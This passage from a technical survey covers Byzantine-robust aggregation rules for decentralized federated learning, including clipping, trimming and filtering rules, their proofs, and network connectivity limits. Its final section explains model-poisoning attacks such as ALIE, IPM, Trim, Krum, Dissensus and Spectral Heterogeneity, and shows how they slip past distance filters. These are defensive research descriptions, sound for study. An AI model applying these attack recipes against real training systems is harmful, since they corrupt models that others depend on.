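An example shows why clipping does better. A client at 0 has honest neighbors at −1, 1 and 2 and one Byzantine neighbor, with *b* = 1. The honest neighbors' differences from the client add up to 2, which is what the rule should return.

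If the attacker sends 10, GTS discards it and gets the correct total, 2, while CS+ shortens it to 2 and gets 4. If the attacker instead sends −1.9, GTS discards the honest 2, which is now the longest difference, and gets −1.9, an error of 3.9. CS+ shortens the 2 to 1.9 and gets 0, an error of 2, which is the largest error any message can cause it to make. GTS can make a larger error because, when it discards the wrong difference, the client both loses an honest model and keeps a bad one.

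On a complete network with equal weights, GTS is the same as nearest-neighbor averaging (NNA), in which a client drops the *f* models farthest from its own and averages the rest. *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that NNA withstands a Byzantine share of up to 1/11, or just under 1/5 if the clients do more computation. The paper assumes that all pairs of clients can communicate, and uses a broadcast protocol that prevents an attacker from sending different models to different clients.

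Wu and colleagues proposed iterative outlier scissor (IOS), which measures distance from an average rather than from the client's own model. Client *i* estimates the number *q* of its Byzantine neighbors and computes the weighted average of all the models it has, including its own. It discards the model farthest from that average, though never its own, and repeats both steps with the remaining models until it has discarded *q*. The weighted average of the rest becomes its new model. In the example, with equal weights and *q* = 1, IOS correctly discards the 10, but it too fails against the −1.9. The average of all five values is then 0.02, and IOS discards the honest 2 because it is slightly farther from that average than the −1.9 is.

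The proofs for these rules differ enormously in how many attackers they cover. According to Gaucher and colleagues, the condition for IOS amounts to 8*b*√*H* ≤ μ₂, where *H* is the number of honest clients, so the tolerated share shrinks as the network grows. For ClippedGossip the condition is roughly *cb* ≤ γμ₂ with a large constant *c*, and the extra factor γ makes it much harder to meet on large sparse networks. Farhadkhani and colleagues put its tolerated share at no more than 1 in 10,240 clients. On a complete network with 100 honest clients and unit weights, the conditions give these numbers:

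| Rule | Condition | Byzantine clients covered |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for any rule | 2*b* < μ₂ | 49 |
| CS+ | 4*b* < μ₂ | 24 |
| GTS (here the same as NNA) | 8*b* < μ₂ | 12 |
| IOS | 8*b*√*H* ≤ μ₂ | 1 |
| ClippedGossip, original proof | share of at most 1/10,240 | 0 |

A rule can work well even if its proven guarantee is weak. When He and colleagues tested ClippedGossip on two moderately connected networks with two attackers, it did consistently well under every attack they tried. Its proof assumes a clipping threshold that a client could compute only if it knew which neighbors were honest. Gaucher and colleagues showed that ClippedGossip with this threshold has ρ = 4, like GTS, which means much of the gap in the table comes from the older analysis. CS+ would reach ρ = 1 if it too could use knowledge of which neighbors are honest. It is not known whether any practical rule can reach ρ =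 1.

Gaucher and colleagues compared the rules in training on MNIST with non-IID data. The 26 honest clients formed two cliques of 13, and each client was also connected to eight clients in the other clique, which gives μ₂ = 16. GTS therefore has a guarantee for one Byzantine neighbor and CS+ for three, while no rule can have a guarantee for eight or more. They tested values of *b* from 1 to 11. CS+ performed well, while an attack aimed at the network's weakest split disrupted GTS, IOS and ClippedGossip. This ranking matches the theory, although each training result comes from a single run.

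An attacker can also halt training by staying silent if honest clients wait for every message. Gaucher and colleagues therefore let a client proceed once the missing messages have a total weight of at most *b*. Their analysis doubles ρ because some of the missing messages may come from slow honest neighbors. CS+ then needs 8*b* < μ₂. On the complete network with 16 honest clients, this reduces the number of attackers it covers from three to one.

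### Agreement improves while the average drifts

A single gossip step rarely brings the clients' models close enough together, so the clients may repeat it before they train again. Each repetition uses more bandwidth and lets the attackers shift the honest average again, by a distance proportional to the remaining disagreement. The shifts get smaller as the clients converge, but they can all be in the same direction.

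When CS+ runs on a complete network with 16 honest clients and one attacker, the bounds of Gaucher and colleagues guarantee that each step cuts the variance of the honest models to at most a quarter of its previous value. If the variance starts at 1, it falls to at most 0.25, then 0.06, then 0.02. The average of the honest models can move by up to 0.5 in the first step, 0.25 in the second and 0.125 in the third. Over any number of steps, these moves add up to at most 1, which equals the initial standard deviation. The total squared error is at most 0.25 after one step. After two, the bounds allow a variance of 0.06 plus a squared shift of 0.56, or about 0.63, so the clients may be further from the initial honest average than after one step, even though they agree more closely.

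In general, let β = 2ρ*b*/μ₂, the fraction of the rule's tolerance that the attackers use up. The squared shift over any number of steps is at most

$$\frac{4\beta}{\gamma(1-\beta)^2}$$

times the starting variance. A small spectral gap makes this worse because the disagreement fades slowly and the attackers get more useful turns. Once γ falls to about β or below, the clients may agree on a value that is further from the honest average than their own models were at the start. Clients can choose a smaller step size η to limit the shift in each step, but they then converge more slowly.

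Farhadkhani and colleagues describe a communication phase with two numbers. The first, α, is the share of the variance that remains, and the second, λ, is the squared shift of the average divided by the starting variance. For NNA with a Byzantine share of at most 1/11, they could only prove that α is at most 0.988, a guaranteed variance reduction of 1.2%. In their experiments, one fifth of the clients were Byzantine, and training with NNA and momentum almost matched the accuracy of ordinary training without attackers under four different attacks. The worst-case bounds are therefore more useful for comparing rules and networks than for predicting accuracy.

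### The error that more training cannot remove

Non-IID data adds an error that no aggregation rule can avoid, even with a server. Suppose nine of ten clients hold 0 and the tenth sends 10. The honest average is 1 if the tenth client is honest and 0 if it is Byzantine. The clients send the same messages in both cases, so any rule is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them. If the tenth client sent 20, the unavoidable error would be twice as large.

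In training, the corresponding quantity is the gradient, the direction in which a client would change the model to reduce its error. Let ζ² be an upper limit on the average squared distance between the honest clients' gradients and their mean. Farhadkhani and colleagues cite a lower bound for the squared length of the average honest gradient that can remain after training. With *f* Byzantine clients out of *n*, it is of the order of

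$$\frac{f}{n}\,\zeta^2$$

This floor doesn't depend on the number of training rounds. It is zero if all honest clients have the same data distribution, because an attacker then cannot pass for an honest client with unusual data.

Random noise from small training batches is easier to deal with. Farhadkhani and colleagues have each client follow momentum, a running average of its recent gradients. The error from this noise then disappears as training continues, but the ζ² part of the error remains.

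A sparse network raises the error floor in the known guarantees. For ClippedGossip, the floor is of the order of δζ²/γ², where δ is the largest Byzantine weight in any honest client's neighborhood. Gaucher and colleagues improved the factor 1/γ² to 1/γ, but only if clients take many gossip steps between training steps. At γ = 0.1, this lowers the factor from 100 to 10.

He et al. tested the effect of the Byzantine weight δ on two cliques joined by a single link. They increased δ while keeping the data and the spectral gap fixed, using an attack that pushes neighbors' models apart. Model quality dropped significantly. At high δ, the average of all honest models did worse than the average within each clique, as had happened with the geometric median and the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 without any attackers.

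### Why classical agreement needs more clients in higher dimensions

The limit at 2*b* = μ₂ does not depend on how many parameters the model has. Older theory on approximate agreement sets a much stricter limit because it requires convex validity as well as convergence to a common value. Gaucher and colleagues cite a 2014 result by Nitin Vaidya that repeated exchanges cannot achieve both with fewer than (*d* + 2)*f* + 1 clients, where *d* is the number of parameters. That is *f* more than a server needs for convex validity. For a single parameter, the minimum is 3*f* + 1, which is the usual one-third limit.

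The dependence on *d* has a geometric reason. A client that doesn't know who is honest must choose a point in the convex hull of every group that might be the honest one. Cambus and colleagues use this argument for training with a server. If three clients are at the corners of a triangle in a plane and one is Byzantine, any two could be the honest pair, and the hull of each pair is the side between them. The three sides have no point in common, so the client has no safe choice. With more parameters, the same problem arises with more clients.

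The center of the triangle is still a reasonable answer. It lies outside the hull of whichever pair is honest, but it is closer to that pair's average than either of the pair's own corners is. Gaucher and colleagues require only this kind of improvement in average squared distance, which is enough for training to converge, so they avoid the dependence on *d*.

### What removing links costs

The easiest way to send fewer messages is to give each client fewer neighbors. Removing a link between honest clients never raises μ₂ and usually lowers it. The table compares six ways of connecting 16 honest clients, all with unit weights. It counts only transfers between honest clients. The last two columns give the largest number of Byzantine neighbors per client that stays below each threshold.

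| Honest network | Transfers per round | μ₂ | Limit for any rule | CS+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 240 | 16 | 7 | 3 |
| Two cliques of 8, six cross-links per client | 208 | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| Two groups of 8, all links across the groups | 128 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Two cliques of 8, one link between them | 114 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Four-by-four grid with joined edges | 64 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring | 32 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

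Cutting traffic by about half, from 240 transfers to 128, reduces the limit from seven Byzantine neighbors to three. The limit also depends on how the links are arranged. Two cliques joined by one link use almost as many transfers as the two groups whose links all run between them, but tolerate no Byzantine neighbors. The grid's μ₂ is ten times that of the two cliques, with little more than half their traffic.

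An older measure of connectivity leads to a similar conclusion. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) uses a definition that LeBlanc and colleagues introduced in 2013. A network is *r*-robust if, for any two separate groups of clients, at least one group has a member with at least *r* neighbors outside that group. (This *r* is a count, not the rate of improvement from the previous section.) The complete network of 16 clients is 8-robust, while the ring is only 1-robust. If every client stops listening to up to *k* neighbors, an *r*-robust network is only guaranteed to remain (*r* − *k*)-robust. Gaucher and colleagues consider the relation between this measure and μ₂ an interesting open question.

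Sparser communication can push a network past this limit, as the previous section's example with 20 Byzantine clients among 100 shows. On a complete network, μ₂ is 80 and 2*b* is 40, well within the limit. With ten random neighbors each, clients send about a tenth as many models, and a typical honest client has eight honest neighbors and two Byzantine ones. In a large random network where every client has eight honest neighbors, μ₂ is about 8 − 2√7 ≈ 2.7, while 2*b* is at least 4. No guarantee based on μ₂ and *b* can cover this network, even though a typical honest client has four times as many honest neighbors as Byzantine ones.

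Designers who don't know where the attackers will be have to plan for bad placements. El Mrini and colleagues point out that methods for fixed sparse networks then need a network that stays connected when any 2*b* − 1 clients are removed, where *b* is now the total number of attackers. Each client therefore needs almost as many neighbors as the early proofs for the trimmed mean require.

In their own method, each client requests models from *s* new random clients every round, so no bridge lasts long enough for an attacker to exploit it. Attackers also cannot flood clients with models, because clients choose whom to ask. For a fixed Byzantine share, *s* only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of clients. With 20% Byzantine clients and 200 rounds, their formula gives *s* = 341 for 100,000 clients and *s* = 376 for a million, which ensures with 99% probability that no honest client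 samples more attackers than planned in any round. This takes far less communication than contacting every client, but any client must be able to reach any other, which is impossible for sensors with short-range radios.

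## Filters that compare neighbors with a client's own model

A client in DFL can be sure only of its own model. The median and the trimmed mean treat that model like any other, if they include it at all. Several rules designed for DFL instead measure how far each neighbor's model is from the client's own. If a model is too far away, they either discard it or shrink its difference from the client's model. NNA and GTS, from the previous section, work this way.

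A client that compares its neighbors' models with its own doesn't necessarily need an honest majority among those neighbors. On the ring of five honest clients described earlier, He and colleagues found that ClippedGossip worked even after one client had lost its honest majority. All five clients had the same data distribution, though, so each client's model was a good approximation of any honest model. With non-IID data, a client can't tell from distance alone whether a neighbor is malicious or has learned something the client hasn't.

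### UBAR and other filters that combine several tests

UBAR comes from the same 2020 paper as worst-client test error, and it puts neighbors through two tests. Client *i* first ranks its neighbors by the distance of their models from its own model $x_i$ and keeps the $m_i$ closest:

$$m_i = |\mathcal{N}_i| - \lceil c_i\,|\mathcal{N}_i| \rceil$$

Here $|\mathcal{N}_i|$ is the number of neighbors, $c_i$ is the fraction of them that are malicious, and the brackets mean rounding up. The client then runs each of the remaining models on a random sample of its own training data. It keeps a model only if its loss (the error that training tries to reduce) is no higher than that of the client's own model:

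$$\mathcal{N}_i^{r} = \{\, j \in \mathcal{N}_i^{s} : \ell_i(x_j) \le \ell_i(x_i) \,\}$$

where $\mathcal{N}_i^{s}$ is the set that passed the first test. The client averages the models that pass both tests, mixes the average with its own model, and takes a training step. If no neighbor passes the second test, the client takes the one with the lowest loss anyway, according to He and colleagues. An attacker can therefore get in by being the least bad of a bad set.

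Papers disagree on whether a client needs to know $c_i$. Fang and colleagues list this knowledge as a requirement of UBAR. The paper on SketchGuard, a later method that screens neighbors using compressed copies of their models, lists UBAR as not requiring it. The formula supports the first view, because a ranking by distance has no natural cutoff and someone has to supply $m_i$. The description by He and colleagues, who use the rule's earlier name, MOZI, also includes such a ratio, which they set to 0.99 in a test without attackers. However, the client can use a cautious guess instead of the true fraction of attackers. If the guess is too high, the client loses some honest models, and if it is too low, the loss test may still catch the remaining attackers.

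The loss test works poorly when data is non-IID, because it measures how well a neighbor's model performs on the client's own data. A client that has only the digits 0 to 2 will judge a model that is good at 3 to 5 to be bad. Fang and colleagues ran UBAR on MNIST without any attackers and got a worst-client error of 0.14, against 0.10 for plain averaging. When each client had only three digits, UBAR's error rose to 0.42 while plain averaging stayed at 0.10. If $c_i$ was zero in these runs, as its definition implies, the distance ranking removed no neighbors and the loss test caused all of the extra error.

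UBAR has no convergence proof either, and He and colleagues consider it suitable only for IID data.

*Byzantine-Robust Aggregation for Securing Decentralized Federated Learning* (Cajaraville-Aboy, Fernández-Vilas and colleagues, 2024) describes WFAgg, a rule that uses three filters. A client that receives *K* models first computes their coordinate-wise median. One filter keeps the *K* − *f* − 1 models closest to that median, where *f* is the estimated number of malicious neighbors. Another keeps the same number of models whose direction is most similar to the median's. The third checks for sudden changes by comparing each neighbor's model with the one that neighbor sent in the previous round, and accepts the model if the change is within one standard deviation of the recent average. A model must pass two of the three filters to count, because an attacker that behaves badly but consistently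 can easily pass the third.

WFAgg differs from the other rules in this section because it compares models with the neighbors' median. The client's own model is used only in the final average, with a weight of 20% in the experiments. WFAgg therefore needs an honest majority in each neighborhood again, as well as the estimate *f*. It also discards honest models by design. In the experiments, each client had eight neighbors, at most two of them malicious, and *f* was 2, so each of the first two filters dropped three models, at least one of which was honest. Losing honest models does little harm when all clients have similar data, and Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues tested only that case. They trained 20 clients on IID MNIST data for ten rounds, whereas Fang and colleagues trained for 2,000 rounds on MNIST.

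DFL-Dual, also from 2024, combines a distance based on the models with one based on data. Each client clusters its neighbors in two stages and judges how trustworthy they are from its own standpoint. Like WFAgg and UBAR, DFL-Dual assumes that a malicious model that passes one test may fail another.

### ClippedGossip shortens what it does not trust

ClippedGossip, which He and colleagues first called self-centered clipping (hence the abbreviation SCCLIP in other papers), doesn't reject anybody. The client takes the difference between each neighbor's model and its own, shortens it if it is longer than a radius $\tau_i$, and then averages as usual:

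$$x_i^{+} = \sum_{j} W_{ij}\big(x_i + \mathrm{clip}(x_j - x_i,\ \tau_i)\big), \qquad \mathrm{clip}(z,\tau) = \min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert z\rVert}\right) z$$

The weights $W_{ij}$ are those of gossip averaging. With a very large radius $\tau_i$, ClippedGossip is ordinary gossip, and with a radius of zero the client trains alone. In between, a neighbor with weight $W_{ij}$ can move the client's model by at most $W_{ij}\tau_i$ per round, whatever it sends. The same limit applies to an honest neighbor with unusual data, but that neighbor can still influence the model in every round. This is why the two cliques with different digits could learn from each other with ClippedGossip.

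The proof uses a specific radius, and its derivation shows the trade-off. Let $V_i$ be the weighted sum of squared distances between client *i* and its *honest* neighbors, and let $\delta_i$ be the total weight of its Byzantine neighbors. Shortening honest differences introduces an error of at most $V_i/\tau_i$, which falls as the radius grows. The Byzantine neighbors can introduce an error of at most $\delta_i\tau_i$, which rises. The two are equal at

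$$\tau_i = \sqrt{V_i/\delta_i}$$

If the client's model already matches those of all its honest neighbors, $V_i$ is zero, so the radius is zero and the attackers have no influence. If there are very few attackers, the radius is very large and the client clips almost nothing.

With this radius, He and colleagues proved that a single exchange brings the honest clients closer, on average, to their original average whenever the Byzantine weight around every client is below γ²/32, where γ is the spectral gap. This severe condition allows a Byzantine weight of about 0.05% on one of their test networks, a small grid with a spectral gap of 0.131. A single Byzantine neighbor of a client with five neighbors can have a weight of 17%, about 300 times as much. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the good results on that network, which are evidence about the attacks used there.

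Researchers also disagree about what a client needs to know to run ClippedGossip, because they are describing different versions of the rule. Fang and colleagues list it among the methods that don't require a client to know the fraction of malicious neighbors. Gaucher and colleagues call its radius an "oracle" choice, since the proof assumes that a client knows which neighbors are honest.

He and colleagues also give a practical radius. The client collects the models closest to its own until their total weight reaches 1 − δ<sub>max</sub> (its own model has to count toward this weight) and computes

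$$\tau_i = \sqrt{\sum_{j\in \mathcal{S}_i} W_{ij}\,\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2}$$

over this set $\mathcal{S}_i$. It no longer needs to know who is honest, but it still needs δ<sub>max</sub>, the largest Byzantine weight around any honest client in the network. Gaucher and colleagues note that no theory supports this version.

The remaining option is a fixed clipping radius, which requires no knowledge about attackers. He and colleagues used a radius of 1 in most of their MNIST experiments and 0.1 on the ring. But no fixed radius can satisfy the robustness condition of Gaucher and colleagues, because attackers can pull the client by up to $\delta_i\tau_i$ even when all honest neighbors agree perfectly. No known version of ClippedGossip therefore keeps its guarantee without knowledge of the attackers. Other clipping rules can have a guarantee without knowing who is honest. CS+, the rule from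 the previous section, has a proof and needs only an upper limit on the weight of Byzantine neighbors.

The test in which ClippedGossip's error grew almost in proportion to δ/γ² used the theoretical radius, which affects how to interpret the result. The choice of radius may matter less for training. He et al. tried fixed radii from 0.1 to 10 on two cliques of five honest clients, with one attacker added to each, and found similar accuracy. The practical radius also did well in each case.

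Fang and colleagues describe SCCLIP as shortening each received *model* to at most the length of the client's own. This rule is much weaker than ClippedGossip, which shortens the difference between the two models to at most τ. A malicious neighbor could send the client's own model with all signs reversed, and the weaker rule would leave it unchanged because its length is the same. If their code follows this description, their poor results for SCCLIP are weak evidence about the rule that He and colleagues analyzed.

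### BALANCE accepts or rejects

In BALANCE, the method of Fang and colleagues, a client makes a yes-or-no decision about each neighbor. In round *t* of *T*, client *i* accepts neighbor *j*'s model if

$$\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert \;\le\; \gamma\, e^{-\kappa t/T}\, \lVert x_i \rVert$$

The right-hand side is the acceptance radius. The settings γ and κ are chosen in advance and have nothing to do with the spectral gap or the robustness constant of earlier sections. The client then averages the accepted models, whose senders form the set $\mathcal{S}_i$, and mixes the result with its own:

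$$x_i^{+} = \alpha\, x_i + \frac{1-\alpha}{|\mathcal{S}_i|}\sum_{j\in \mathcal{S}_i} x_j$$

This filter requires one distance calculation per neighbor and no extra messages. The client doesn't need to know how many neighbors are malicious, but someone has to choose γ, κ and the total number of rounds. The defaults are γ = 0.3, κ = 1 and α = 0.5, so the radius starts at 30% of the length of the client's own model and shrinks to 11%. It shrinks because honest models are expected to come closer together as training converges.

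A single distance test limits both length and direction. At a radius of 30%, an accepted model must be between 70% and 130% as long as the client's own, and its direction can differ by at most about 17 degrees. By the last round, the limits tighten to 89% to 111% and about 6 degrees.

The formula is undefined for a client that rejects all its neighbors, because it would average an empty set. The obvious fix is for the client to keep its own model for that round. If clients start from independent random models, this would happen to all of them in the first round. Those models are almost at right angles to each other, as random vectors with many entries usually are, so the distance between two of them is about 141% of their length. Yet Fang and colleagues report that BALANCE reached the same worst-client error of 0.10 on MNIST when the clients had different initial models. Perhaps those models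 were quite similar, or the code handles an empty set in some other way. This is worth checking before using BALANCE without a common initial model.

### One neighborhood, two rules

Suppose a client's model has two parameters, currently (10, 0), so its length is 10. Its neighbors A, B and C are honest, but C has unusual data. The fourth neighbor, M, is malicious and sends the client's own model with the signs reversed. ClippedGossip gives each of the five models a weight of 0.2 and uses the practical radius with δ<sub>max</sub> = 0.2. The three closest neighbors are A, B and C, so the radius is √(0.2 × (1 + 4 + 16)) ≈ 2.05. With its default settings, BALANCE has a radius of 3 at the start and 1.1 at the end.

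| Neighbor | Model | Distance | ClippedGossip | BALANCE, start | BALANCE, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (11, 0) | 1 | full difference | accepted | accepted |
| B | (10, 2) | 2 | full difference | accepted | rejected |
| C | (10, 4) | 4 | shortened to 2.05 | rejected | rejected |
| M | (−10, 0) | 20 | shortened to 2.05 | rejected | rejected |
| Client's new model | | | (9.79, 0.81) | (10.25, 0.50) | (10.50, 0) |

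Plain gossip averaging would have given (6.2, 1.2), or (10.2, 1.2) if M had sent back a copy of the client's own model. ClippedGossip keeps some of both M's and C's influence. BALANCE removes M's influence completely, but it also discards whatever C has learned.

With the theoretical radius, 4.58 in this example, ClippedGossip would not clip C's difference, but it would also give M more influence, and the result would be (9.28, 1.2). The practical radius does better here, but it is less than half the theoretical radius, whereas He and colleagues describe it as "a bit smaller".

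M can do better by sending a less extreme model, such as (7.1, 0), which is 2.9 away from the client's model and just inside BALANCE's starting radius. BALANCE then accepts A, B and M, and the client ends at (9.68, 0.33). M alone pulls it by 0.48. In ClippedGossip, M is now closer than C and replaces it in the calculation of the radius, which falls to 1.64. M's own pull is only 0.33, but the attacker also gains by reducing the influence of honest neighbors, because the client now shortens B's difference as well as C's.

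Another difference is that ClippedGossip's practical radius depends on the actual distances between models, while BALANCE's depends only on the length of the client's own model and the round number. If A, B and C were all within 0.5 of the client, BALANCE would still accept any model within a distance of 3 at the start of training, so M could be six times as far away as any honest neighbor.

### What the theorems for BALANCE guarantee

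Fang and colleagues proved two theorems about BALANCE. For strongly convex problems, any honest client's final model satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[F(x_i^T) - F^*\big] \le (1-\mu\eta)^T\big[F(x_i^0) - F^*\big] + \frac{2L\eta\sigma^2}{\mu} + \frac{2\gamma\rho\psi(1-\alpha)}{\mu\eta}$$

Here, *F* is the loss on the overall data distribution, $F^*$ is its minimum, and η is the learning rate. The constants μ and *L* are the smallest and largest curvature of the loss, σ² is the noise from small batches, and ρ and ψ are upper bounds on the lengths of the gradients and the honest models, respectively. The other theorem, for non-convex problems, bounds the average squared gradient instead and has a similar last term, 4γρψ(1 − α)/η.

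The first term vanishes as training continues, at the same rate as without attackers, and Fang and colleagues conclude that attacks don't hurt the convergence rate. The second term is ordinary noise. But the last term remains however long the clients train, and reducing the learning rate makes it larger, because each training step then corrects less of the neighbors' influence.

The rest of this subsection is a reading of the theorems and not something that Fang and colleagues state. Their proof writes one round as a training step plus a disturbance,

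$$x_i^{t+1} = x_i^t - \eta\, g_i^t + \frac{1-\alpha}{|\mathcal{S}_i|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{S}_i}\big(x_j^{t+1/2} - x_i^{t+1/2}\big)$$

where $g_i^t$ is the gradient on the client's batch and the superscript *t* + 1/2 marks models after local training. The proof uses only one fact about the disturbance, which is that its length is at most (1 − α)γψ. This is true of any accepted model, so honest and malicious neighbors enter the bound in exactly the same way, as a nuisance of limited size.

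The bound doesn't depend on how many of a client's neighbors are honest or malicious. The theorems assume that the honest subgraph is connected, but the proof never uses this assumption, and the same bound would hold for a client surrounded entirely by attackers. If α is set to 1, every client ignores its neighbors, and the last term disappears, leaving a standard guarantee for training alone. The bound is therefore best when clients don't collaborate. It limits the harm that neighbors can do, but it doesn't show that exchanging models helps.

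In the analysis of ClippedGossip on a complete network, the leading noise term is proportional to δ + 1/*n*, where δ is the Byzantine weight and *n* is the number of clients. With few attackers, the noise therefore partly averages out as more clients join.

This also explains why BALANCE's theorems don't conflict with the limit at 2*b* = μ₂. That limit concerns clients that need information from each other, while the theorems assume IID data, meaning that every honest client's gradients point, on average, toward the minimum of the same overall loss. Such a client could get near that minimum without any neighbors. BALANCE has no proof for non-IID data, where collaboration matters most, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments go beyond the IID assumption.

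Even with IID data, the bound is too loose to be informative at the default settings. Let *G* be the largest gradient that an honest client can encounter, and suppose that the best model is no longer than ψ. Smoothness then implies *G* ≤ 2*L*ψ. The theorem requires η ≤ 1/(4*L*), so with γ = 0.3 and α = 0.5 the last term is

$$\frac{0.3\,\rho\psi}{\mu\eta} \;\ge\; \frac{1.2\,L\rho\psi}{\mu} \;\ge\; \frac{0.6\,G^2}{\mu}$$

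But strong convexity alone implies that the excess loss is at most 0.5*G*²/μ for any model the client might hold, so the guaranteed limit is higher than the worst possible result. The same calculation for the non-convex theorem gives a limit of at least 1.2*G*² on a quantity that cannot exceed *G*². A sharper proof could probably give a lower limit, since this one uses the starting radius throughout even though the radius shrinks.

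The case for BALANCE therefore rests on experiments. On MNIST without attackers, its worst-client error was 0.10, against 0.29 for clients that trained alone, so collaboration helped there. When malicious clients sent only random noise, the error was 0.05 with α = 0.1 and 0.10 with α = 0.9, so clients that relied more on their neighbors did better, even though the theorem's bound decreases as α increases.

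### Too tight or too loose

With non-IID data, there may be no acceptance radius that separates honest models from malicious ones. In the example above, the honest model C is at distance 4 from the client's own model, while the malicious model M can be placed at distance 2.9, so any radius that admits C also admits M. A smaller radius limits how far M can pull the client's model, but it excludes C and, as it shrinks further, B.

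Fang and colleagues varied γ and κ and found high errors at either extreme. When γ was too large, clients accepted malicious models. When κ was too large, the radius shrank so fast that clients rejected honest neighbors. At κ = 5, the final radius would be 0.2% of the length of the client's own model instead of 11%.

Fang and colleagues also tested two variants of BALANCE on MNIST against seven attacks. One kept the radius at its starting value. Its worst-client error was at most 0.14, compared with 0.11 for the standard version, so shrinking the radius helped only slightly. They suggest that attacks late in training do less damage anyway. In their tests, the coordinate-wise median had an error of 0.55 when attacked only in the first half of training and 0.38 when attacked only in the second half.

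In the other variant, a client accepted a neighbor's model only if its distance from the client's own model was within the usual limit and no greater than the median distance among neighbors. The client therefore rejected about half its neighbors' models in every round, malicious or not. The error remained at 0.10 without attackers but rose to as much as 0.18 under attack, which Fang and colleagues attribute to the rejection of too many honest models.

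These experiments show little sign that BALANCE, with its default settings, excludes honest clients with unusual data. Even when each client had data for only three digits, the worst-client error without attackers was 0.10, the same as for plain averaging. But in that test, every client's data was about equally unusual. A harder case would be the power utility from the background section, with one substation whose equipment differs from all the others. That substation's model may fall outside every other client's radius while the rest of the network trains well.

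Its exclusion could also become permanent. If a client and its neighbors reject each other's models, the client continues to train on its own data and aggregation no longer brings the models closer together, while the acceptance radius keeps shrinking. With ClippedGossip, the client and its neighbors would still shift each other's models slightly in every round, as long as the clipping radius stayed above zero.

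Rejection in BALANCE can be one-sided as well, because each client measures distance relative to the length of its own model. Suppose two honest clients have models of length 10 and 8 that are 2.7 apart. At the start of training, the first has a radius of 3 and accepts the second, but the second has a radius of 2.4 and rejects the first. The second client's data then influences the first client's model, but not the reverse. Even when two clients accept each other, they often give each other different weights, because the weight depends on how many neighbors each has accepted. This brings back the bias described earlier, in which some clients' data counts for more than others'.

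An operator could see from the worst-client error that a client had been excluded, but not whether to widen the radius, because a client trains alone both when its radius is tight and when its neighbors are malicious.

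## Poisoning attacks that existing aggregators let through

Any acceptance radius wide enough for honest clients with unusual data also admits malicious models that differ from a client's own by no more than honest models do. One such model does little harm, but an attacker can push in the same direction every round, whereas honest differences point in many directions and partly cancel out. He et al. note that the strongest attacks exploit the variance of honest gradients and build up a bias over time.

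Suppose that honest values for each parameter scatter randomly around their average with a standard deviation of σ. A client takes the mean of ten models, two of which are malicious and lie 0.5σ below the honest average in every parameter. In one round, the attackers shift the mean by 0.1σ, less than the 0.28σ by which the scatter of the eight honest models typically shifts it. If training corrected neither, the attack's shifts would add up to 10σ over 100 rounds, but those from the scatter would typically add up to only 2.8σ.

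Distance tests don't catch these attackers. With *d* parameters, a typical honest model lies σ√*d* from the honest average, and the malicious models lie half as far from it. An honest client's model is typically 1.41σ√*d* from an honest neighbor's model and 1.12σ√*d* from a malicious one. A client that ranks its neighbors by distance would therefore rank the attackers as the most trustworthy.

### Attacks designed for a server

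One example is a simple version of ALIE ("a little is enough"), which shifts each parameter of the honest average by a small multiple of that parameter's standard deviation. The attacker doesn't need to know which aggregator the clients use.

In an inner-product manipulation (IPM) attack, malicious clients send the honest average multiplied by −ε, where ε > 0. If a server takes the mean of 16 honest updates and four malicious ones, the result is (16 − 4ε)/20 times the honest average. When ε exceeds 4, this multiplier is negative, so the model moves in the opposite direction to the honest average. Against a robust rule, the attacker has to choose a smaller ε so that the malicious updates don't stand out.

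*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* introduces the Trim and Krum attacks, which target particular aggregation rules. In the Trim attack, the malicious clients work out which way each parameter is moving and send values just beyond the honest range on the opposite side. Suppose eight clients are honest and two are malicious, and the trimmed mean drops two values from each end. If the malicious values are the lowest, the rule drops both of them, but it also drops the two highest honest values, so the result is the mean of the six lowest honest values. For normally distributed honest values, this is about 0.38σ below the honest average.

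Krum selects a model with close neighbors. In the Krum attack, the malicious clients send nearly identical models, so that each has close neighbors, and move them as far in the wrong direction as they can while Krum still selects one of them.

Adaptive attacks generalize this approach. The attacker starts from the result it expects without an attack, adds a harmful disturbance, and scales up the disturbance as far as it can without making the malicious model conspicuous. In the version that Fang and colleagues use, the attacker knows the aggregator and all the honest models.

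Attacks designed for federated learning with a central server can look weaker than they are when run unchanged in DFL. On a sparse network, the average of all honest models may be far from any model that a particular client receives, so a malicious model near that average stands out. Gaucher and colleagues therefore start from the victim's own model and search for the size of shift that does the most damage to each client. They warn that a trimming rule removes a badly tuned attack, after which training proceeds as if there were no attackers. A low error can therefore result from a poor attack rather than a good aggregation rule.

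### Attacks that use the network

Dissensus, which He and colleagues designed for DFL, tries to keep honest clients from agreeing. A Byzantine neighbor *j* sends client *i* the model

$$x_j = x_i - \varepsilon_i\, \frac{\sum_{k\ \text{honest}} W_{ik}(x_k - x_i)}{\sum_{k\ \text{Byzantine}} W_{ik}}$$

The numerator is the total pull of the client's honest neighbors, and the attacker pulls the other way. If the client uses plain gossip averaging, its new model is

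$$x_i^{+} = x_i + (1-\varepsilon_i)\sum_{k\ \text{honest}} W_{ik}(x_k - x_i)$$

At ε = 1, the client stays where it is, as if it had no neighbors, and above 1 it moves away from them. The attacker has to use a smaller ε against a robust rule. The value −1.9 that defeated GTS in an earlier example was a Dissensus attack with ε = 0.95, since the honest differences added up to 2. He et al. also used Dissensus in their experiment with two cliques and a growing Byzantine weight.

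Gaucher and colleagues derived the same attack by finding the push that most increases the disagreement between neighbors after one round. They then looked for the push that does the most damage over many rounds. Gossip averaging removes some patterns of disagreement more slowly than others, so an attacker should put all its effort into the slowest. That pattern is the Fiedler vector, the eigenvector for the algebraic connectivity μ₂, and its entries are positive on one side of the network's weakest split and negative on the other. Their attack, Spectral Heterogeneity, pushes the two sides apart.

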